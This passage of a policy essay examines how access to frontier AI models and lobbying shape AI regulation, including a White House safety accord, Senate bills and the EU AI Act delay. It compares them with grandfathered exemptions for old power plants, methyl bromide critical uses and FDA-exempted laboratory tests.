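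Few customers have an owner with better political connections than Cursor's. A month after OpenAI's notice, Musk sat beside President Trump at a White House lunch. Yet the two companies settled the dispute with a new contract, and neither is known to have asked the government to intervene. Cursor is unusual, though, and a smaller customer with a single supplier might have had to accept the loss or complain to a regulator.

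Such a customer might well want more regulation of developers. Constantin points out that European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier cuts them off. A company that has built its business on one model could gain from a legal minimum notice period or a right to know why it lost access. These commercial protections would do little for safety, but insecure access can give customers a reason to support some checks on developers.

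### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary AI safety accord with six company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. They promised to have internal controls, to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls worked, and to have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. Some of the companies already did some of this or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

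Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but its supporters disagreed about how much further to go. Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the problem as solved.

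Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord aimed to balance regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Narayanan's point is fair for a first agreement in a fast-moving field, but it depends on the companies keeping their promises.

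The first deadlines will test that. On December 3, officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, evidently in response to the summer's break-ins. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

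Each company will hire its own auditor, so the auditors will depend on developers for money as well as access. METR, by contrast, refuses payment from the companies it examines. An auditor can do little about a company that ignores its findings unless the board acts or the auditor is free to publish them. The accord is therefore weaker than oversight by a body with its own powers.

Two of the six signatories, Google and Nvidia, are also launch partners in Glasswing. But Google develops frontier models and Nvidia supplies most of the chips that run them, so both would have been at the White House even without Glasswing. Amazon and Microsoft, also launch partners, did not sign, and neither did any bank, hospital or other ordinary customer. The government made this bargain with the industry it was supposed to check, and customers had no visible part in it.

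### Two bills in the Senate

On the day of the accord, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have made some of these duties compulsory. The bill would have required developers to provide access to new models 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

These reporting deadlines were not especially strict. The EU's are tighter, at 15 days and two days. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, passed the same year, allows 72 hours. The early access would have been a bigger change, because the June executive order lets developers refuse it.

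Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked another AI bill, from Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. One senator's objection, even without a coalition behind it, is enough to stop the Senate from passing a bill by unanimous consent, the fast procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote. The bill can still go through a committee and reach the floor in the usual way, though few bills do.

Both senators had their own reasons. In 2025, Cruz led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. That was more than six months before OpenAI and Anthropic started their vetted programs, so Cruz did not need access holders to persuade him that AI rules were harmful. Paul has also held up the information-sharing law that industry groups wanted renewed, which he probably would not have done if he were simply doing what business asked.

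Someone may still have encouraged the objections, more likely the developers than their customers, because Warner's bill would have bound developers directly. The developers may also have made the bill look less urgent by signing the accord, whether or not they intended to. The timing fits Tillipman's view of why developers accept voluntary systems, but Cruz's record makes it likely that he would have objected at any other time.

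### Who lobbied, and for what

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The increase in lobbying is unsurprising, since Congress is considering at least 99 AI bills, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, and federal agencies can award these companies contracts or investigate them. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found industry leaders preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats despite their warm welcome at the White House. A company facing these conditions would hire more lobbyists even if it sold every model to everyone on the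 same terms.

Lobbying disclosures are weak evidence of who blocked a rule. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and which issues and bills they discuss, but not which side they take or how much they spend on each bill. A bank that lists AI among thirty subjects may have spent most of its lobbying money on capital requirements. So even a full set of disclosures from Glasswing's members would show whether they had lobbied on Warner's bill, but not whether they opposed it.

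Both sides of the fight over AI regulation have money, but the side against it has more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the gap when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO itself noted that some of the companies favour more oversight, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, and OpenAI's Brockman helped to launch a network of political committees called Leading the Future in August 2025, with over $100 million in commitments. That is nearly three times what the three companies have spent on federal lobbying since 2024.

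Public statements are a better guide to positions than spending is. The fights over the two state laws produced many of them.

| Group | Position on the 2025 state laws |
|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had made certain European or federal commitments as complying with state rules. |
| Investors | Leading the Future, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. |
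| Vetted access holders | None. The vetted programs began in 2026. |
| Business users | The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, together with the technology association TechNet. |

The Chamber's opposition is a little odd, because SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and hardly any of the Chamber's members develop such models. The Chamber and TechNet argued that a rule based on company size would miss smaller developers whose models were just as dangerous. That criticism is reasonable, but also convenient for large developers. Trade associations represent both developers and customers, so an outsider cannot easily tell whose interest a letter reflects. Members that buy AI may also have feared that developers would pass on their costs, or that a law on developers would lead to a law on users.

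Both laws passed despite the opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI had opposed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Peltzman's model predicts this sort of compromise, though Hochul's wish to match California may also explain some of it.

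Developers and investors supplied most of the organised opposition in each of these fights, before anyone had vetted access to protect. TechNet, for example, was among the opponents before several of its members joined Glasswing, so if it opposes the next safety bill, Glasswing is unlikely to be the cause. Glasswing would be a more plausible cause if a partner that had supported or ignored the state laws opposed a similar federal law.

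### The European campaign for delay

European companies have organised against binding rules more openly than American customers have. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can supervise them. Businesses that use these systems have duties too, including monitoring the systems' performance and keeping their records. Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

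On July 3, 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Carrefour were among the signatories. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules, and wanted to postpone both the high-risk duties and the general-purpose model rules that were due to take effect a month later. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, refused to support the call because he thought a delay did not go far enough.

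A Commission spokesman rejected the idea the next day, saying there would be no pause or grace period. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. But in September, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended pausing the high-risk rules. On November 19, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. According to The National Law Review, those duties will now begin on December 2, 2027, and the duties for regulated products will begin on August 2, 2028.

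The companies asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 months for regulated products. They got no delay for the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the act that matters most for overseeing frontier developers. Still, a rule that would otherwise have taken effect did not, so this is a much clearer case of a successful coalition for delay than anything that happened in Washington in 2026.

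It is uncertain how much credit the companies deserve for the delay. Large American technology firms also wanted it, the Trump administration was attacking European digital rules, and several European governments had doubts about the timetable. The Commission also had a practical reason to wait, because the standards for how to comply were late. Without them, a careful company could spend a great deal and still not know whether it had done enough. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the delay harmed the public interest before calling it capture, and postponing a rule until companies can follow it may not be harmful.

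Vetted access cannot explain the campaign, because the signatories wrote seven months before OpenAI's pilot and nine months before Glasswing. Many of them were ordinary buyers of AI, such as aircraft makers and retailers. In the spring of 2026, European banks were still asking for access to Mythos while the amendment the campaign had sought was moving through the EU's institutions.

Compliance costs are enough to explain why they wanted a delay. Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to screen job applicants, and would have to spend €3 million preparing for the high-risk duties and then €1.5 million a year complying with them. A 16-month delay saves it €2 million in running costs and postpones the €3 million. The benefit is the same whether it uses Mythos, an open-weight model or software it wrote itself. A competitor that has already paid to prepare gains less. Like Yandle's bootleggers, it might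 even prefer the duties to start on time so that others have to pay as well.

A few dozen large companies could share the little work a letter required and organise through an existing group, even though Olson's theory might suggest that the thousands of firms affected by the act would leave the campaign to one another. The American investment firm General Catalyst had led the launch of that group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, in February 2025 to promote AI in Europe. The initiative published the letter, and its members included a developer, the French company Mistral. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, signed as an industrial company and became Mistral's largest shareholder two months later. So ordinary customers did not act alone, but Mistral's presence and an investor's help would not have persuaded an airline to sign if it had expected the rules to cost it nothing.

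Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Colorado, where a 2024 law placed duties on businesses that use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. After businesses objected, legislators voted in August 2025 to postpone the law's start from February to June 2026. SB 53, which places no duties on ordinary users, took effect on January 1, 2026 as planned. Two laws are limited evidence, but the difference is consistent with business users mainly resisting rules about their own conduct.

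This makes an effect of tiered access harder to detect. If a bank with Mythos opposes a rule that would make users audit their AI systems, it may be defending its access, or it may be avoiding the cost of audits, which banks without Mythos would also face. A rule that binds only developers, as Warner's would have, is a better test because most customers would not have to pay for audits. If customers with access campaigned against such a rule while other customers ignored it, audit costs would be unlikely to explain the opposition.

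## Exemptions for old power plants and for methyl bromide

The vetted AI programs are less than a year old, so evidence of what happens when people have decades to defend a privilege has to come from older cases, such as two American environmental exemptions. In the 1970s, Congress wrote pollution rules for new power plants, largely spared existing ones, and set no date for the exemption to end. The owners of old plants were still fighting over it in court 30 years later. Farmers and food companies that wanted to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide after 2005, by contrast, had to win permission again every year, and the last American "critical use" ended after 12 years.

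### Why old plants were worth keeping

The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act led to national emission standards for new plants. The 1977 amendments added a permit process, New Source Review, which requires new plants to install up-to-date pollution controls. These rules grandfathered plants that already existed, exempting them unless their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions.

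Hsu (2006) describes respectable arguments for the exemption. Owners had built their plants under the old rules, and a sudden change would be unfair to them and discourage investment. It is also cheaper to install controls while building a plant than to add them later. Stavins (2005) recounts in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that supporters expected emissions to fall as cleaner plants replaced old ones.

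But the exemption gave owners a reason not to retire old plants. Suppose an old coal plant costs $90 million a year to run, and that cost rises by $2 million each year as the plant ages. A new plant costs $100 million a year, including construction, or $120 million with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Adding scrubbers to the old plant would cost $26 million a year. The old plant emits 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, or 5,000 with scrubbers. A new one emits 40,000, or 4,000 with them.

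| Rule | Owner replaces the old plant after | Emissions over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| No scrubbers required | 5 years | 650,000 tons |
| Scrubbers on new plants only | 15 years | 750,000 tons |
| Scrubbers on all plants | 2 years | 62,000 tons |

In this example, a rule that covers only new plants leaves the air dirtier for 15 years than it would be with no rule. The rule makes up for the extra pollution within three years of the old plant's closure. The exemption saves the owner $234 million over the 15 years compared with a rule for all plants. The owner cannot sell the exemption separately and keeps it only by continuing to run the plant.

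Stavins states the same logic as an equation. An owner gets the most profit by replacing a machine at the age T at which

NR − C(T) = r·Π

where NR is the machine's yearly revenue after running costs, C(T) is its yearly maintenance cost at that age, r is the interest rate, and Π is the present value of the profits from it and all its replacements. In a competitive industry Π is zero, so owners run a machine until maintenance uses up its revenue. A strict rule for new machines makes them more expensive, so companies build them only if revenue per machine rises. Higher revenue also pays for more maintenance on old machines, which therefore last longer.

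### What happened to plant life and emissions

The studies that Stavins reviewed largely agree that the rules kept old plants running, but they disagree about whether this made the air dirtier. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, enough to raise an average of 15 years to more than 18. But they mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests this is because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so older ones may not have been much dirtier. Maloney and Brady, using different data, concluded that delayed retirements had harmed the environment.

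The exemption also affected how much utilities ran each plant. Scrubbers were expensive to run, so when demand was low, utilities cut output at new plants with scrubbers and ran older plants at full capacity, according to a study by Stanton.

In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation*, Stavins wrote that New Source Review had worsened environmental quality. The survey supports a more careful claim, that the program did worse than a rule covering old and new plants alike would have, but that rules exempting old plants might be worse than no regulation only in limited cases.

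### The fight over "modification"

An owner who could replace worn parts without "modifying" a plant could keep the exemption almost indefinitely. The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change" that increases emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long excluded routine maintenance. The EPA decided what was routine case by case, based on the work's purpose, extent, frequency and cost. In 1999, the government began enforcement actions against utilities, accusing them of passing off major life-extending projects as maintenance. One target was Duke Energy, which had carried out 29 projects at its plants between 1988 and 2000 without permits, according to the Federalist Society's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp*.

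Four years later, the EPA tried to widen the exclusion. Its 2003 rule let owners replace equipment with something functionally equivalent, even if emissions rose, as long as the parts cost no more than 20% of what it would cost to replace the whole unit. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) accepted that the Bush administration's policy would encourage some useful modernisation, but argued that it would discourage other modernisation.

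The rule never took effect. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended it in December 2003 and struck it down in March 2006 in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges held that "any physical change" covered every kind of physical change, and wrote that it would take "a Humpty Dumpty world" for an agency to be able to ignore a word as broad as "any".

In that case, industry groups and 11 states, including the coal producer Wyoming, intervened to defend the rule, and three more states filed a brief supporting it. New York and 14 other states challenged it, along with environmental groups. Calpine, a power company that mostly ran newer gas-fired plants, also filed a brief against the rule. It had a commercial reason to oppose the rule, which would have benefited its rivals more than it benefited Calpine. The owners of old plants plainly organised to protect their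 exemption, but defending the rule in court does not prove that they got the EPA to write it.

Duke's case depended on how to measure an increase in emissions. Suppose a plant emits two tons an hour and runs for 6,000 hours a year. An overhaul makes it more reliable, so it runs for 7,500 hours, and its yearly emissions rise from 12,000 tons to 15,000. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2007), Duke argued that it had not needed permits because none of its projects had raised the hourly rate, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed them on April 2, 2007, rejecting the view that the EPA had to define "modification" in the same way for the permit program as for the older emission standards. Four weeks later, it declined to hear the government's appeal over the 2003 rule, according to eNewsUSA's *Supreme Court Denies Hearing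 Air Equipment Replacement Case* (2007).

These defeats stopped the owners from widening the exemption but did not end it. At about this time, Potts reported that more than 60% of power plants were still wholly exempt from many of the act's requirements. But in 1990 Congress had created a trading program that covered old plants, limited total sulphur dioxide emissions, and let plants buy and sell permits to emit. An open-ended exemption can therefore lose much of its value without being repealed, but in this case it took 20 years.

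### Whether the exemption bought the votes

Supporters of the original bargain can reply that without the exemption there might have been no law. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke's book *Struggling for Air* traces the exemption to political compromises, according to *Grandfathering Coal* (2016). Oren (2016) writes in *Struggling for Context* that Revesz and Lienke still consider it the law's "tragic flaw".

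Stavins explains why the compromise would have appealed to legislators. It put most of the cost on plants that had not been built yet, whose future owners and workers could not complain. Owners of existing equipment can resist, as California's car owners did in the 1960s when they successfully fought a plan to make them add pollution controls. Environmental groups could count strict standards for new plants as progress, and existing companies could even welcome the standards because they raised the cost of entering the market.

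This makes the reply plausible, but it does not explain why the exemption needed to last forever. If Congress had ended it after ten years, the owner in the example would have replaced the old plant then, and would still have saved $204 million of the $234 million. Emissions over 15 years would have been 520,000 tons instead of 750,000. A ten-year exemption could therefore have won nearly the same support with much less pollution. Nash and Revesz also argued that fairness does not justify exemptions that lack significant limits. But a ten-year limit would have given the owners ten years to prepare a campaign for an extension.

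### Methyl bromide and the yearly request

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, weeds and disease-causing organisms in soil before planting, and pests in stored food. It also damages the ozone layer. In 1992, the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, added it to the chemicals they would control. The United States planned to end production in 2001, but in 1998 Congress delayed this to 2005, the date the treaty had by then set for developed countries.

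After that date, the treaty allowed only a few uses. A use counted as "critical" only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and the user had no technically and economically feasible substitute. The user's country also had to show that it was researching alternatives and reducing emissions, and that existing stocks would not meet the need.

Growers and food companies applied to the EPA with data on their costs and on the alternatives they had tried. The EPA checked the data and consulted the Department of Agriculture, and the State Department sent a national request to the treaty's secretariat. An international committee of technical experts reviewed the request, and the treaty's members then decided how much to allow. Each round took up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. Permission to produce or import methyl bromide expired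 at the end of the calendar year. The EPA (2006) reminded users that they had to apply again even if they had succeeded before.

American growers were a strong constituency at first. *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey, 2006) reports that the EPA received 57 petitions from commercial growers in 2003. The United States asked to use 39% of its 1991 level in 2005, the largest request of any industrialised country. At a meeting in Nairobi, some delegates questioned whether the Americans needed so much, and the members postponed the decision. President George W. Bush and some members of Congress considered leaving the treaty. At a special meeting in 2004, the members approved 37%, nearly the full request.

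The growers' supporters in Congress also backed a bill, H.R. 1257, to allow methyl bromide production for critical uses whether or not the treaty's members agreed. It stalled in a House subcommittee. Environmental campaigners attacked the exemption, as the Pesticide Action Network did in *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole*.

The quantities in the table are in tonnes and come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

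| Year of use | US request | US approval | Approval for all developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 484 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 270 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 35 |

Canada received the last approval, for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat strawberry plants in 2025. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol noted in *Decision XXXVI/8* that Canada had committed not to apply for 2026.

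### Why the growers' exemption shrank

The international reviewers made few of the cuts. From 2005 to 2016, the treaty's members approved 88% of the total the United States requested, while the requests fell by 98%. Most of the reduction therefore happened before the United States submitted its requests, although officials may have asked for less because they expected a hard review.

According to the EPA's rule for 2016 (Federal Register, 2015), rice millers, pet food makers and the California Date Commission, whose uses the EPA had approved for 2014, did not apply. Producers of walnuts, dried plums, figs and raisins did apply, as did Florida tomato growers, California almond growers and the national association of golf course superintendents. The government left all of them out of its national request because the EPA found that they had feasible alternatives. Only California strawberries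 and dry-cured ham remained. The number of American industries in the request fell from 17 for 2006 to one for 2017.

Yearly renewal helped in three ways. It put the burden of proof on the users, whereas the government had to take Duke to court and prove that its projects needed permits. It let officials end exemptions one industry at a time, as each found a substitute, rather than fight all the growers at once. An industry that had switched had little reason to keep lobbying for those that had not, and might have preferred its competitors to lose a cheap pesticide. Finally, a stalemate worked against the users, because growers needed a new decision every year, while a power company kept its exemption if Congress did nothing.

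Published figures made the process harder to manipulate. In *Decision XVII/9*, the Parties to the Montreal Protocol told their experts to report each year how much methyl bromide each country had requested and received for each use, and how much it had licensed or used. Anyone could see if a country was asking for more of the chemical while its neighbours grew the same crop without it.

But yearly renewal did little to reduce approvals where users lacked a substitute. Australia's approvals stayed between 29 and 30 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2023. Canada's were 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020, largely because Prince Edward Island, where the strawberry plants grew, did not allow the main alternative pesticides for fear of contaminating groundwater. Under the same treaty process, the European Union's approvals fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009. So the availability of substitutes,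 local rules and governments' willingness to refuse their own farmers probably mattered at least as much as the yearly deadline.

Use also fell more slowly than the approved amounts. American companies held 9,974 tonnes of old stock in 2005, more than the total approved for that year, and for years they could sell some of it for uses that had no exemption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warned that countries using up old stocks had not necessarily adopted alternatives. By the end of 2014, only 158 tonnes of the American stock remained, so by then use really had declined.

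Methyl bromide also has an open-ended exemption for quarantine treatments, which kill pests in traded goods. The treaty does not limit this use. In 2015, when the critical-use exemption had almost disappeared, the EPA said it continued to support the quarantine exemption. The two exemptions are not entirely comparable, because a quarantine treatment has to meet a stricter standard than one that protects a crop, so substitutes are harder to find. But quarantine users do not need to apply each year, so nobody has to show that a particular user still lacks a substitute.

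Power plants were also harder to regulate than pesticides. A plant lasts for decades and is very expensive to replace, whereas a grower buys new methyl bromide each season. Given Pierson's point about set-up costs, we would expect a longer fight over the plants even if both exemptions had come up for renewal every year. The growers also faced foreign governments, and the United States would have lost its right to trade the chemical with other members if it had left the treaty. No foreign government had similar leverage over American utilities.

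### Access to AI with and without an end date

If AI access follows the pattern of the power plants, open-ended access will be hardest to remove where holders have built something expensive and long-lasting on it. The White House's list of trusted partners has no end date, but its members' investments in that access are so far small compared with the cost of a power station. Models also go out of date within months, so a law that exempted existing models from safety tests would do less harm than one that exempted existing plants from scrubbers.

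Developers could extend such an exemption by updating an old model instead of releasing a new one. If a law required tests only for new or "substantially modified" models, developers would have the same reason as Duke to argue about what counts as a modification. Anthropic might describe version 5.2 of a model as maintenance of version 5.1, while a regulator might call it a new model. A rule based on a model's capabilities rather than its age would avoid much of this argument.

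Judging by the methyl bromide case, a tier with yearly renewal will shrink as public models catch up, provided that holders must prove they still need it. Under an AI version of the critical-use test, a bank might have to show that no public model could find the same flaws in its software. Companies that could not show this would leave the tier one at a time, and those that remained would have fewer allies. If public models caught up and the tier did not shrink, the renewals would probably be a formality.

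Whether a tier continues or expires by default affects how long it lasts, even if political support is the same. Suppose that each year officials have a 20% chance of agreeing to end a tier, a 30% chance of agreeing to keep it, and a 50% chance of not agreeing. An open-ended tier continues if they cannot agree, so it has an 80% chance of lasting each year and about a 33% chance of lasting five. A tier that needs annual renewal has a 30% chance of lasting each year and about a 0.2% chance of lasting five. Real renewals are not independent of one another, as Canada's six identical approvals show, but a coalition that is good at delaying decisions would still much prefer the open-ended tier.

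Having to renew their access could also make AI access holders more afraid of officials. The growers who used methyl bromide needed a new approval every year, yet they lobbied openly, petitioned the EPA and sought help from Congress. They knew the criteria and applied as industries, so an official could not easily punish one strawberry farmer for complaining. The White House's trusted partners seem to need clearance for each new model, so their access is also insecure, but they lack the published rules that made it safe for the growers to complain.

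## Laboratory tests exempted by the US drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose not to enforce the medical device law of 1976 for most of the tests that US laboratories make for their own use. This exemption was informal, unlike the one Congress gave old power plants by statute or the ones treaty members gave methyl bromide growers a year at a time. The FDA tried repeatedly to change this policy and gave up in 2025. By then the laboratories and their allies had stopped it at least once, which makes this the closest precedent for an informal exemption whose beneficiaries form a coalition that blocks oversight.

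### A law the FDA did not apply

A hospital can buy a diagnostic test as a kit from a manufacturer, or a laboratory can develop one. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The laboratory must hold a federal certificate for complex testing.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sort devices into three classes by risk. Makers generally have to register with the FDA and report harm, and makers of the riskiest devices need approval before selling them. The FDA has long maintained that a test is a device whoever makes it, but it used enforcement discretion for most laboratory-developed tests, meaning it chose not to apply rules it said it had the power to apply. It did not require registration, reports of harm, manufacturing standards or review before use for these tests. By the FDA's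 account, the policy "developed as a matter of practice", so officials never had to defend it at a hearing or set a date for it to end.

The exemption made sense at first. In the 1970s, laboratories made these tests in small numbers for local patients, often to detect rare diseases. Specialists did the work by hand, and the doctors who used the results usually worked in the same hospital. The FDA kept some riskier tests outside the exemption, such as genetic tests sold directly to consumers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*.

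Another agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), monitors the quality of laboratories' work. But as ProPublica reported, no federal agency checks that a laboratory-developed test works as claimed before patients rely on it, and none can order a recall.

### How the exemption gained defenders

Large companies now run laboratory-developed tests on samples from all over the country, and doctors use the results to diagnose cancer and choose treatments. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and advocacy organisation, estimated that 12,000 laboratories were likely to use such tests. ProPublica reports that at least half of pregnant Americans get a laboratory-developed prenatal screening test. CSPI, a consumer group, blames the "regulatory vacuum" for the growth of the market. Advances in genetics would have expanded testing under almost any rules, but the exemption probably sped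 up the growth. Because of the exemption, laboratories also built their businesses without planning for FDA review.

Several organisations represented these laboratories. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA) represents commercial laboratories, and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) represents academic medical centres (hospitals tied to medical schools). Professional societies include the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP). Twelve thousand laboratories would be a latent group in Olson's terms, but many of their staff already belonged to societies that offered training and conferences.

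The exemption also made its harms hard to detect. Laboratories did not have to list their tests, so nobody had a reliable count of them. When manufacturers' reports showed that biotin, a common food supplement, was distorting the results of some of their tests, the FDA got several of them redesigned. It could not look for the same fault in laboratory-developed tests because they were not in its database. A regulator that waives reporting along with its other requirements loses the evidence it would later need to end the exemption.

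### The draft guidance of 2014

In 2014, after earlier efforts in the 1990s and 2000s, the FDA published draft guidance under which it would regulate riskier tests more strictly. The next year, it described 20 tests it considered problematic. In November 2016 it delayed the final version, and in January 2017 it said it would not issue one. The FDA explained that it acted "at the request of various stakeholders" and wanted to give Congress time to write a law (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2022).

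CSPI attributes the retreat to pressure from industry and Congress, and the FDA's wording supports this. But the delay also came in the month of a presidential election that changed the party in power. The FDA might well have hesitated to finish a contested policy just before a new administration took office, even if no laboratory had complained.

### The VALID Act

Congress considered a bill, the VALID Act, that would have put kits and laboratory-developed tests into one new legal category and given the FDA clear authority over both. The FDA would have reviewed only high-risk tests and phased in the reviews. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and senators included it in their 2022 bill to renew the fees that companies pay the FDA. But Congress left it out of both the law that renewed the fees and the government spending law it passed that December, according to the Congressional Research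 Service's *Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests* (2024).

The supporters included businesses that already faced FDA rules. *AdvaMed, ACLA working on 11th hour bid for diagnostics reform* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reported that AdvaMed, which represents makers of devices and test kits, joined Pew and other groups in a letter to Congress on December 12. Kit makers had an obvious commercial motive, because a laboratory could compete with an approved kit without paying for approval. Pew argued for patient safety, so the alliance looked much like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The professions were also divided. The College of American Pathologists signed the letter, according to Dark Daily's *Congress Holds Off on Enabling FDA Regulation of Clinical Laboratory-Developed Tests*.

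ACLA had been one of the strongest opponents of FDA regulation, but by 2022 it was negotiating. Its president, Susan Van Meter, who had run AdvaMed's diagnostics division until that March, said laboratories needed certainty about their oversight. ACLA did not endorse the bill, but it took credit for several changes, including an exemption for tests already in use and a transition of five to six years.

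Academic medical centres were harder to win over. The AAMC argued that the centres lacked the staff to handle FDA reviews and that the reviews would delay tests for patients with urgent needs. In 2022 the AAMC spent at least $300,000, and AMP at least $189,000, on lobbying that included the bill. AMP also gave laboratory leaders sample letters and arranged meetings with their representatives. According to ASCP (2023), its members sent more than 10,000 letters, or about 19 for each member of Congress.

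Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill in the House, blamed its defeat on a "full-court press" by university laboratories. He told ProPublica that academic centres are large employers in every state, which gives them "a pretty big voice". Some legislators had pushed during the summer to exempt these centres, and on December 7 the drafters were still working on a partial exemption, according to Inside Health Policy's *Pew, AdvaMed, Others Push For VALID As Clock Ticks On Govt. Funding*.

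Industry sources told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had kept the bill out of the spending law. She had argued that the bill would overburden academic centres. Senator Rand Paul, who would later block an AI bill, also opposed it. Paul had proposed a rival bill to keep oversight with CMS, and an aide said AMP had brought the issue to the senator's attention several years earlier.

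### Harm, innovation and access

The FDA's best evidence of faulty tests comes from New York, which reviews laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may use them on samples from the state. New York could not approve more than half of the applications as first submitted because of design flaws, weak data or other problems. The FDA also cited a comparison in which only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly identified every genetic variant in a set of samples. A reanalysis raised the number to 8, but the approved kit still did better.

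The New York figures show that review catches errors, but they don't measure how many patients those errors would have harmed, because a laboratory can fix a faulty application before any patient takes the test. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, made a similar objection to some of the FDA's own examples, which were tests the agency had reviewed and then rejected or had the laboratory revise. But most states have no reviewer like New York's, and the FDA noted that some laboratories may use one version of a test for New Yorkers and another for everyone else.

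Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, asked in 2022 whether he needed "a pile of dead bodies" before anyone acted. Laboratories could fairly reply that the FDA had not shown that their tests caused many deaths. But laboratories did not have to report harm, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that the tests were safe.

The laboratories' strongest argument concerned rare diseases. The FDA estimated that preparing a test for review would cost between about $250,000 and $4.5 million. For a hospital test used on 500 patients a year for five years, that would add $100 to $1,800 per patient. For a prenatal screening test used on 500,000 patients a year over the same period, even the highest estimate would add less than $2 per patient. The argument is therefore good only for rarely used tests. The FDA had a special route for rare conditions, but it was limited to 8,000 tests a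 year nationwide, and only six diagnostic products had used it in more than 30 years.

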